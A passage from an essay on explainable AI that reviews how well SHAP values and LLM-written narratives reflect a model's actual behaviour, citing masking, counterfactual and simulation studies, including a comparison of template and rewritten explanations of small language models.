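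Two other measures test the whole set of features that a text names. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when the model loses those features, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when the model keeps only those. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness value and a low sufficiency value. A text that names only the job gets 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 for comprehensiveness and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for sufficiency. A text that names only the savings gets 0.30 and 0.40. The job does better on both measures, so the SHAP table ranks the two features correctly, even though its amounts don't predict the effect of removing either one.

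*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) applies a similar test to models that predict the spread of cancer. The researchers masked features one by one, from most to least important by SHAP value or the reverse. If SHAP ranks the features correctly, masking the most important first should change the prediction sooner. For most cancers the prediction did change much sooner, but for breast cancer the curves for the two orders were extremely close. The paper still counts every plot as evidence of at least moderate faithfulness, which seems generous for breast cancer.

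The model may never have been trained on records with the gaps that masking creates, so its output may reflect the gaps themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this objection to removal tests on language models, and adds that a language model may ignore the input and rely on memorized information. Changing savings from yes to no avoids creating gaps, provided that applicants matching the changed record exist.

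In the remaining test, proposed in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a reader uses the explanation to predict the model's output on a changed case. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this test with people and LLM judges, and treats it as a special case of measuring faithfulness. Of these tests, only this one would catch a true sentence that readers misunderstand. But a bad result is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the attribution, the prose or the reader.

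### Narratives tested against a model's behaviour

Few researchers have run any of these tests on narratives. The changed-inputs experiment by Lukassen and colleagues came closest for tabular data, and adding a narrative to the SHAP table made no significant difference. The judges were worst at recognising the weeks in which the forecast hardly moved, getting only 19% to 25% of those answers right. One would expect this mistake from readers who assume that a large SHAP value means a large effect, though the forecast hardly moved in only eight of the 60 weeks.

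Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested the rewriting step itself. They explained three small language models that answer questions about a passage. A method based on Shapley values picked out the sentence in the passage that mattered most to an answer. A template then quoted that sentence, or GPT-4o-mini rewrote the evidence fluently under an instruction to add nothing. GPT-5-mini had to predict how the same model would answer another question about the passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over having no explanation:

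| Explained model | Template | GPT-4o-mini's rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.7 | 2.4 |

Rewriting lost most of the benefit. For Llama, a template that quoted a random sentence gained 4.5 points, which shows that the attribution had picked out something useful.

The result is weaker evidence against narratives than it appears, because the prompts printed in the paper don't give GPT-5-mini the passage, and a quoted sentence may contain the answer to the next question. In one example, the template quotes a sentence about an engineer's invention of 1804 and his patent of 1805, while the rewritten version keeps only the patent. A reader of the template could answer a question about the earlier invention without learning anything about the model. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, the gain shrank to 3.9 points for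 the template and 0.6 for the rewriting, so the template still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

Still, the experiments on SHAP narratives lack this comparison with a template. A rewritten table of loan features would lose less information, because a sentence about savings can include everything in that row. Running Hong and Roth's comparison on a credit model, with changed applicants instead of new questions, would show whether that is enough.

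Two further studies concern language models rather than models of tabular data, but they are relevant to the kinds of claim that narratives make. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of strengthening or weakening each feature. SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered (correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the experiment) but none of the direction of their effect, which almost every sentence in a narrative states.

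*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own unusual behaviour, then had five other models use the explanations to predict how the trained models would respond to altered prompts. The explanations helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, many of them wrong. "Without savings the score would be 0.20 lower" is the same kind of claim. With a tabular model, a system can check it by running the model once before the reader sees the sentence, or include the true figure in the language model's prompt.
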